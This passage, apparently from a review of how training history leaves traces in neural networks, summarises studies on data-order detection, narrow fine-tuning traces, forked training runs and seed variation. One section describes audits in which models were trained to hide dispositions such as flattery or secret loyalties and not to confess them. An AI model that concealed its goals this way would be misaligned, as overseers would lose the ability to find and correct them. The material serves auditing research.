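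The tester takes a random sample of examples from the run and notes when each one occurred. The suspect network supplies a probability for each example. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester can improve the comparison by dividing by the probability that an unrelated network gives. The last step is to compute the rank correlation r between these probabilities and the training order. For n examples, the strength of the evidence depends on

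t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

where values much above 3 are very unlikely to arise by chance. The correlations in these experiments were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With 1,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 gives a t of about 0.3, which means nothing. With a million examples it gives a t of 10.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 networks fine-tuned from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after its developers had trained it on another 544 billion tokens.

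The method also revealed an apparent error in the documentation for one Pythia model. The model was reportedly trained on a data set with the duplicates removed, but its predictions followed the order of the version that still had them (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Anyone who compared it with its ordinary counterpart to measure the effect of removing duplicates was probably comparing two networks trained on the same data.

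The tester has to know the training order already, and few developers publish it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for signs of that order inside the network instead. They fine-tuned a language model of about a billion weights on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model could not recognise anyone from pretraining. They then asked the finished network a new question about each string and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output.

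The six sets' average activations lay along a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane. A simple classifier trained on the activations for some of the strings correctly identified whether other strings came from the first set or the last about 90% of the time.

A set's position on the line depends mainly on how recently the network was trained on it. Training on an early set again moved it to the "most recent" end, and giving a set three times as much training also moved it toward that end. Material first used early in training could therefore look recent. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, with simple data and models of up to 8 billion weights, and leave open whether the order of pretraining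 data could be recovered this way.

### The subject of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a network on a single subject can leave a trace of that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 networks fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as repeating false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned versions of each network. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original version's activations from the fine-tuned version's and averaged the differences over all the samples.

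The average differences reflected the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. To interpret the differences, Minder and colleagues inserted them into the network as it processed a neutral prompt and noted which words became more likely. For a network fine-tuned on baking documents, these included words like "culinary". The researchers also added the differences to the activations while the network wrote an answer. When asked for a joke, a network fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks.

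An AI agent that received these results and could send the networks five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, an agent did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every document in the fine-tuning data is about baking, a network can reduce its error by representing baking for every input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with its value from before fine-tuning. The network's error went up on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text it went down in two of the three models they tried, as one would expect from overfitting.

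The researchers warn that these networks may not be good proxies for assistants with more varied training. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers mixed the narrow documents with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In two of the three models, mixing weakened the trace considerably, with a fairly small loss in how well the network learned the false facts. The strength of a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much the data changed the network's behaviour.

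### Searching for hidden objectives

Some researchers train a disposition into a network, train the network to conceal it, and then check whether investigators can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, with teams of researchers looking for a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company later gave the same task to an AI agent. Unlike the human teams, the agent could attempt the task many times, because researchers can reset it.

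The agent could talk to the network, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of the network's internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. These rates may be too high, since Anthropic had also used the exercise while developing the agent. They also overstate what can be learned from the weights alone, because the training-data search was one of the two most important tools.

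Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested an agent that had no access to training data. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden dispositions, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They instilled each disposition in some versions with conversations that demonstrated it and in others with documents that described it, and they used two methods to train the networks not to confess.

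With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the disposition in 35.5% of investigations. The most useful extra tool, a second model that wrote many varied openings for the network to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Most of the gain came from networks trained on documents, with which the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. Interpretability tools helped with some document-trained networks but did little for those trained on conversations. So how easily an investigator can find a disposition depends on how training instilled it, although Sheshadri and colleagues asked the agent only to name the disposition, not to explain its origin.

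### Differences that outlast identical training

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether later training erases the effects of earlier training once two networks perform equally well. The experiment used pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same initial weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. After learning the remaining digits, both trained on all ten, with the same images in the same batches.

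Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this point within 10,000 updates. To compare the networks internally, Mutlu ran 2,000 test images through both and recorded the activations at two layers. A measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) then shows how far two networks agree about which images resemble each other. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations at one layer, with a row for each image and the average of each column subtracted. Then

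CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Mutlu's history score is 1 minus the average CKA of the two layers:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) / 2

The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.86. The networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of images, despite nearly equal accuracy. Mutlu trained another five pairs for 50,000 updates. Their average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. With only five pairs, the increase could be chance, but the difference between paired networks showed no sign of shrinking.

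The result held even when both stages contained all ten digits and only the rotation of the images changed, with five matched pairs averaging a score of 0.162. Both networks kept much the same information, since new classifiers trained on either network's activations did about equally well when they had plenty of examples. The networks had arranged that information differently, and such differences may go unnoticed until someone trains the networks further.

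These networks are tiny and their task is easy, and Mutlu doesn't claim that large models would show an effect of the same size. The controls also don't compare networks that learned the digits in the same order but with the images shuffled differently, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from the order of the tasks and how much would follow from any early difference. Computing the score requires both networks, so it can't show which digits a single network learned first.

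### Traces and originating causes

A trace is evidence that training included a certain ingredient, but it doesn't show whether that ingredient was an originating cause. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues produced flattery in some networks with demonstrations and in others with documents. Suppose an investigator recovered every conversation in the training data of a network trained on demonstrations, in the right order, and identified the network's parent. The investigator would know that the demonstrations were there, but not whether the network would have flattered users without them. If the recipe had also included the documents, it might well have. Better methods for reading traces would give a fuller account of R and s, but they wouldn't show what training without the demonstrations would have produced.

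Traces can still rule out some explanations, because something absent from training can't have caused a disposition. If a lineage test shows that a network does not descend from a suspected parent, its disposition did not come from the parent's weights, though it could have come from training on the parent's outputs (distillation). Failing to find traces of particular subject matter rules out much less, since mixing in unrelated text can hide the traces while leaving much of the effect on behaviour in place.

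## Copies separated partway through training

In a fork, researchers copy a checkpoint and train the copies separately. Of all experiments on networks, this one most resembles a study of identical twins. After the checkpoint, researchers include a particular ingredient in one copy's training and leave it out of another's. Comparing the copies can show what difference the ingredient makes, which researchers can't learn from traces in finished weights.

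The experimenter also chooses when the copies separate. Suppose copies separated at step 1,000 end up behaving differently, while copies separated at step 5,000 end up behaving alike. Then training between those two steps must have settled the outcome, at least for that run.

### Bacteria regrown from frozen ancestors

An experiment in evolutionary biology used the same design. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* recounts that Richard Lenski of Michigan State University started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988. His laboratory moved them into fresh broth every day and froze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The samples work like checkpoints because the bacteria in them can be revived.

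The broth contained a little sugar and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the 12 populations began to live on the citrate. This might have taken so long because the ability needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because it needed earlier mutations that had no visible effect on citrate use but made the last step possible.

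The two explanations predict different results if evolution restarts from the frozen samples. Old and recent samples should regain the ability equally often if one rare mutation was enough, but recent samples should do so more often if earlier mutations made the ability more likely to evolve.

Lenski's group published three sets of these replays in 2008. Bacteria regained the ability to use citrate in 4 of 72 cultures in the first set, 5 of 340 in the second and 8 of 2,800 in the third. All 17 successes came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The group found no citrate users among roughly 17 trillion cells grown from the original ancestor and from samples of the first 15,000 generations, so at least one preparatory mutation had probably appeared by generation 20,000. Most replays from later samples also failed, so the earlier history made the ability more likely but not certain.

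The replays gave an approximate date for the change but could not identify it, so the researchers sequenced the genomes of dozens of bacteria from different times. They found that the immediate cause was a duplicated stretch of DNA, which switched on a gene for importing citrate when oxygen was present. The sequences also suggested that at least two earlier mutations had prepared the way.

### When a training run settles

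Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out when chance stops affecting where a training run ends up. They worked with networks that classify images, and their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network for k steps and copy it.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own random order of images and its own random alterations to them.
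3. Mix the two sets of final weights in different proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights, a mixture has the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. Write E(α) for its error. Then

instability = (highest value of E(α)) − (E(0) + E(1)) / 2

If both networks misclassify 8% of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 60%, the instability is 52 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable if its instability is below 2 points.

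One can picture error as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible set of weights and training moves downhill. Two trained networks lie in the same valley if the straight line between them stays low, and in different valleys if it crosses a ridge. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, uses the same test and calls the height of the ridge the loss barrier.

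When the copies separated at the initial weights, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Every network became stable at some later fork, as measured by error on test images:

| Network | Images | Earliest stable fork |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The initial weights |
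| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% of the way through training |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

Copies that fork later have less time to drift apart, which could produce this pattern by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the networks, training the copies for the full number of steps after the fork, however late it occurred. The results were indistinguishable from the originals, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the fork rather than the remaining training time.

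Two networks can behave identically even if there is a ridge between them. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with the task of reproducing the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve this task perfectly, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), always give an output of 0, which creates a high ridge. In real networks, reordering the hidden units can have a similar effect. Conversely, two networks joined by a low line in the same valley can still give different answers to individual questions.

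### A change to one weight

The copies in these experiments receive different data from the fork onwards, so chance keeps adding differences between them until training ends. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this source of difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any later divergence could only come from that alteration.

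The researchers altered the weights in two ways. One imitated an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to a chosen size, and the other moved the weights in random directions. They expressed the size of each change relative to the network's initial weights.

With a ResNet-20 trained on small photographs, a change of 0.01% at the start of training was enough to leave the copies separated by a large barrier at the end. Changing just one of the network's more than 250,000 weights was also enough. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% produced any barrier.

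Kwok and colleagues compared the trained copies by the distance between their weights, the barrier, the barrier after reordering one copy's hidden units to match the other's, and the similarity of their activations. Reordering did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned somewhat different solutions rather than the same solution with its units in a different order. A better matching method might still find a lower barrier, but the activations also differed more when the change was earlier or larger.

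Larger batches, a slower increase in step size at the beginning, and a wider network with fewer layers each made training less sensitive. Even combining the slower increase with the wider, shallower network did not eliminate the barriers that followed a change to the initial weights.

If rounding errors differ between two same-seed runs from the first step, they change the weights when this kind of network is most sensitive. The rerun may therefore end in a different valley from the original, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

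### One pretrained model, fine-tuned many times

Most developers who adapt a language model start from weights that someone else has pretrained. When they fine-tune those weights several times, the runs share all of pretraining and separate only when fine-tuning begins. This very long shared history might seem to leave little room for chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, but the order of examples differed, as did the initial weights of a small output layer added for the task.

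The 100 networks performed very similarly on ordinary test questions. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. All 100 networks answered 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used questions designed to expose a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Depending on the seed, a researcher who had fine-tuned BERT once might have concluded that it ignores word order completely or that it has partly learned to use it.

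Test scores can exaggerate how much networks differ in accuracy. Two networks that would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of questions usually get slightly different scores on a finite test, because they happen to fail on different questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real variation, using two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 separate times to recognise paraphrases.

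| | Standard deviation of test error | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Squaring these figures gives the share of variance that comes from real differences between networks, which is about 7% for the smaller networks and about 86% for the larger ones. Choosing the BERT-base seed that scores best on one test is therefore nearly useless. The top 15% of its seeds on the validation questions scored only 0.09 points above average on the test questions. But the limited number of test questions can't explain the range from 0% to 66% among McCoy's networks, which were also the smaller kind. Fine-tunings of one model can have almost the same real accuracy on familiar questions and still handle unfamiliar ones very differently.

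Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied the straight-line test to McCoy's 100 networks and found two main valleys. Networks that relied on shared words could mostly be mixed with each other without much increase in error, and so could networks that took account of sentence structure, but a ridge of higher error separated the two groups. The researchers measured the ridge on ordinary questions, where the groups score about the same, yet a network's valley predicted how it would do on the trick questions. They found similar groups when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions.

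They also followed the networks during fine-tuning. Some of those near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the larger group. Those well inside a group moved further in as training continued, so longer training would not have stopped them from relying on the shortcut. This partly answers Hebbar and Hubinger's question about whether differing runs form clusters or a continuum. The networks formed distinct clusters, but those near the boundary behaved in an intermediate way.

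Longer pretraining might remove this variation. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues this by comparing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer. Different fine-tunings of RoBERTa ended up in the same valley. The post suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run uses it. Developers usually stop pretraining the largest language models while they are still improving, so the post predicts that the results of fine-tuning them will depend more on chance.

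Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly, by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in the same pretraining run. Pretrained networks could withstand changes orders of magnitude larger than untrained ones could. More pretraining generally made image networks more stable, but language models did not follow this pattern. On two of five tasks, a BERT-type model had larger barriers when fine-tuned from its last checkpoint, at 2 million steps, than from checkpoints at 20,000 or 200,000 steps. OLMo, a model of the kind now used for chat assistants, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa must therefore have some other cause, or depend on the task.

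### Fine-tuning larger models

Recent studies of larger models don't agree on how much chance matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek. For several weeks they tried to improve its test scores with better data. They then repeated one of their fine-tunings with two other seeds, and the score varied more between seeds than it had in response to any of their improvements:

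| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The second network did much worse at logic and often failed to finish in the required format. It still reasoned in Greek as consistently as the others, and at similar length. Every relevant training example used Greek reasoning, which may be why that habit did not depend on the seed.

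Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail in this way. Three runs are too few to establish that rate. By the exact method used earlier for refusals, one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. They also calculate that, with the standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds found here, a fair comparison of two data sets would need about 11 seeds for each to detect a difference of 6.3 points nine times out of ten. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40, and the team did not have the resources for either number.

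Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that sets the size of each training step. They hoped some schedule would produce a network that learned the advice equally well while becoming less harmful in general, but they found little variation.

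To measure success, they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This was 16 or 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only between 1.5 and about 4 points on the largest sets, which had 200 and 320 questions. The large difference on the small set was probably due to which questions happened to be in it. Networks that had learned the risky advice better, as measured by training loss, mostly behaved worse elsewhere.

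Fine-tuned networks do not always vary on unfamiliar inputs. The spread of misbehaviour from financial advice to other subjects changed little across the schedules in this experiment, whereas BERT's use of word order depended heavily on the seed. The experiment covered only one model, one data set and a limited range of schedules, so another kind of change might still produce a better result.

### Six branches with different final text

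In the experiments so far, researchers mostly let the branches diverge by chance. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) instead used a fork to test whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how well its refusals survive later training.

They began with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model of about a billion weights, saved after 49 billion tokens. From it they made six branches and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already read. The branches received different text in this final window:

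- educational web pages
- web pages selected with another filter
- writing about values and how AI models should behave
- safety text, which described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and criticised them
- mathematical web pages
- artificially generated educational text

Forking made this practical because the six windows took 3 billion tokens in total, while training six models from the beginning to the same point would have taken 297 billion.

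All six branches then went through the same post-training. They were first fine-tuned with supervision on 100,000 example conversations, some of which demonstrated refusals. Preference training followed, using 60,000 pairs of answers, and raised the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. The pairs were meant to make the model more helpful and did not target refusals.

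After supervised fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests, followed instructions and answered general questions about equally well. The web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average across three tests, and the safety branch 88.2%. Preference training then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%, and the safety branch's by 24.0 points, to about 64%.

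Lu and colleagues call this loss "erosion". Measuring erosion, not just the final refusal rate, rules out the possibility that the safety branch refused more at the end because it had refused more at the start. They also checked that preference training had changed the weights of both branches by about the same amount.

The difference was not peculiar to one kind of post-training or one model. The team repeated the comparison with preferences collected from people, with reinforcement learning on two kinds of arithmetic problem, and with Pythia, another model of about a billion weights. The safety branch lost less every time:

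| Experiment | Refusals lost, web branch (points) | Refusals lost, safety branch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main preference training | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preferences collected from people | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, main preference training | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In both reinforcement learning experiments, the two branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The Pythia comparison is harder to interpret because its safety branch started with a lower refusal rate than its web branch (79.6% against 84.3%).

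Among the other four branches, the second set of web pages and the mathematics gave no protection. The writing about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did but had no consistent effect, so copying the wording of refusals is unlikely to explain the safety text's effect. The generated educational text protected refusals on some tests, and after preference training its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch (p = 0.59). Text unrelated to safety may therefore provide some of the same protection, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

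Lu and colleagues also tested whether the safety text had to come last. They trained two more branches on the safety text and the second set of web pages, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three tests, the branch trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points, and the branch trained on it first lost about 36. An inventory of the training data would be the same for both branches.

The effect faded when the fork came later. On the full set of test questions, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points at the original fork. At a fork after 504 billion tokens, the figure was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds, so it could easily be zero. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. By then, the same 500 million tokens were only about 0.01% of the text the model had been trained on. At the original fork, a window of 5 million tokens, a similar fraction,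 also had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues conclude that the size of the window relative to earlier training determines its effect. Companies typically train models of this size on trillions of tokens, so a window of 500 million tokens at the end would probably do little to preserve their refusals.

There are other reasons for caution. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests in the main experiment, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The team used three seeds only for post-training and testing, so the small spreads between seeds don't include chance variation from training on the final window. The repetition with Pythia and the experiment on order make a fluke less likely, since both involved training on new windows.

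Tests of behaviour can miss differences left by training. Mutlu's small networks had equal accuracy but kept internal differences from their earlier training. In Lu's experiment, two language models that passed the same tests responded differently to the same further training. Researchers could also have found this by putting copies of either model through preference training, but only comparing the branches could show that the final window was responsible.

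### Causes from before the fork

Comparing branches can't reveal the effect of anything that happened before the fork. All of Lu's branches had been trained on the same 49 billion tokens by then, which probably included many examples of people declining requests. If a model needs such examples before it can learn to refuse, the comparison wouldn't show it, because every branch had them. The demonstrations of refusal in supervised fine-tuning came after the fork, so the team could have tested their effect by leaving them out of some branches. Testing the effect of the earlier text would require a fork from an earlier checkpoint.

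A series of forks can narrow down when a cause acted, as the replays did with citrate. The method requires enough saved checkpoints, and its results apply only to the run those checkpoints came from. For example, three branches of one checkpoint might refuse 88%, 90% and 92% of harmful requests, while three from another run of the same recipe refuse 58%, 60% and 62%. The outcome would look settled in each run, and more branches from either checkpoint would not reveal the difference between the runs. Post-training one network a hundred times has the same limit, because it samples pretraining only once.

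Lenski's 12 populations of bacteria show the same limitation. They had a common ancestor, and only one had evolved the ability to use citrate by the time of the replays. Someone who studied only late samples from that population could not have known how unusual its history was.

Branches that fork at the first training step share only their initial weights and whatever parts of the training recipe the researchers leave unchanged. Forking this early saves no compute, because every branch needs a full training run.

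## Complete reruns of pretraining: where networks agree and where they differ

A rerun with a new seed shares only its recipe with the original run, so any similarity between the two networks must come from the recipe and any difference must come from chance. Reruns of language models agree closely in average performance and in the order in which they learn things. They agree less on individual predictions, and they sometimes behave in opposite ways on inputs unlike their training data. The experiments below used networks without post-training, so they don't measure refusals.

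### Ten runs at each of five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 new runs to the original Pythia runs, making ten networks at each of five sizes. They tested these networks on eight sets of questions. Four sets were so hard that networks of every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, networks of the same size had similar accuracy whatever their seed, except for two of the largest networks.

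Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. To compare answers, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two networks give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If c is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that the networks agree on 62.5% of the questions. Each network's agreement with the first seed was about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. The team suspects that early on, all the networks were choosing the same wrong default answers.

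Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the networks' activations to recover seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, names and sentiment. The classifiers' performance followed nearly the same timetable for every seed. It began to improve around step 1,000, rose rapidly until about step 10,000, and then mostly levelled off, except in the smallest networks.

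The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Both runs had sudden spikes in training error and drops in accuracy, and ended more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. To find out when they went wrong, the team described the weights at every checkpoint with a few statistics, such as their overall size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The eight normal runs passed through the states in a single sequence. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual next step, and later fell back to a state they had already left. Their weights became abnormal long before their test scores did.

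Ten runs are too few to establish how often such failures happen. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, by the exact method used earlier.

### A shared order of learning

Some of the agreement between runs extends to networks with different recipes. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared language models with n-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it has followed the previous n − 1 words. A 1-gram model uses only how common each word is. The researchers trained 18 networks, using the same six seeds for each of three architectures, and added the Pythia models and a set of GPT-2 models, giving 1,418 checkpoints in total.

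Every model's predictions went through the same stages, first resembling plain word frequencies, then 2-gram predictions, then 3-gram predictions, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the researchers tested. As the predictions came to resemble those of longer n-grams, they resembled those of shorter ones less, especially in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that the 18 new networks gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. Among the GPT-2 models, a single checkpoint from one run differed noticeably from the other seeds.

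Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word influences these stages most. The order stayed the same when they varied architecture, data and size, so none of those choices seems to cause it. The 18 new networks were small and were each trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so for two of the architectures the evidence covers just the beginning of training.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, provide a check at a larger size. They were studying whether a model benefits from 500 steps of practice on strings of interleaved brackets before it sees any ordinary text. They trained networks of 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, with and without the brackets, using three seeds for each:

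| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks, no brackets | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change with brackets | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test, no brackets | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change with brackets | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Any one of the three seeds would have given nearly the right answer about the benchmark average. On grammar, the brackets appear to do slight harm with one seed and to help with another. Scores on parts of the grammar test varied much more. On sentences with words such as "ever" and "any", which fit only in certain contexts, the networks trained without brackets scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. But scores on this part of the test also vary a lot between checkpoints of a single run, so the choice of seed may not account for the whole gap.

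### Measuring how far predictions diverge

A correlation between predictions can make networks look more alike than they are. Suppose two networks both predict words purely by frequency, but one is much more confident than the other. The probabilities they give to different words will rise and fall together, so the correlation will be nearly perfect, even though the probabilities themselves are quite different. For this reason Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities directly. If P and Q are the probabilities that two networks give to each possible next token x, then

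KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where Σ means adding up over all tokens. The result is 0 if the networks agree exactly and grows as they differ. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. One network gives them 50% each, and the other gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Starting from the second network instead gives 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues define divergence between seeds as the average over pairs of networks and over many contexts.

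They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the divergence on 4,662 tokens of text that the networks had not trained on. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | What the networks do |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context, each in its own way |
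| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Become more alike again, if they are large enough |

All the networks improved steadily throughout, so in the third phase each was getting closer to the real statistics of the text while moving away from the others. A developer watching only the training error would not have noticed the divergence.

In the fourth phase, larger networks reconverged faster. The smallest barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they were at the start, when their predictions were close to uniform. The five seeds included seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million weights, so the largest networks may look less alike here than typical runs would. The reconvergence begins at about the time networks form induction heads, components that help them continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise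 training, though the timing alone can't establish this.

Averages over all tokens hide large differences in agreement between kinds of words. By the end of training, the networks agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of a text's meaning, and on rare words they ended further apart than they began.

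### Whether the same components form again

Two runs that make similar predictions may compute them differently. This affects how far researchers can generalise from ablation results, because a rerun might lack the component that a behaviour depends on in the original network.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for matching attention heads. An attention head is a component that determines, for each token, how much information to take from each token before it. On any given prompt these amounts form a grid of numbers, so researchers can compare heads from separate runs without having to match individual weights. The team trained 26 designs of small language model, with 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest, which had 124 million weights. They scored each head as follows:

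1. Run the same prompts through two networks and compute the cosine similarity between the grids of a head in the first and a head in the second.
2. Average this over the prompts, for every head in the same layer of the second network, and keep the highest average.
3. Repeat with every other seed and average the results.

A score of 1 means that every rerun contains a head with the same pattern. In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.7 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. Deeper networks had a larger dip in the middle. The scores also fell as the prompts got longer. They probably overstate the similarity, because the numbers in these grids are never negative, which raises the cosines, and because the method always keeps the best match.

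In later layers, removing the heads that recurred least tended to have a slightly larger effect, but the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream, the running total to which all components add their results, was more consistent between runs than the heads were. The researchers measured the stream with CKA, which is on a different scale from their measure for heads, so the size of the gap means little. The stream's consistency is still a plausible explanation of how reruns can give similar outputs with different parts, since several combinations of heads can add up to much the same total.

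Bali and colleagues also switched to an optimiser with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Heads in the deeper networks then recurred much more reliably across reruns, while the networks predicted text about as well as before. Weight decay therefore makes it safer to generalise findings about a single network's components, though a developer comparing performance alone would have no reason to prefer it.

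### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

The differences so far are mostly matters of degree, but on some tasks the runs fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each network size, so they could plot the whole range of outcomes rather than an average of a few.

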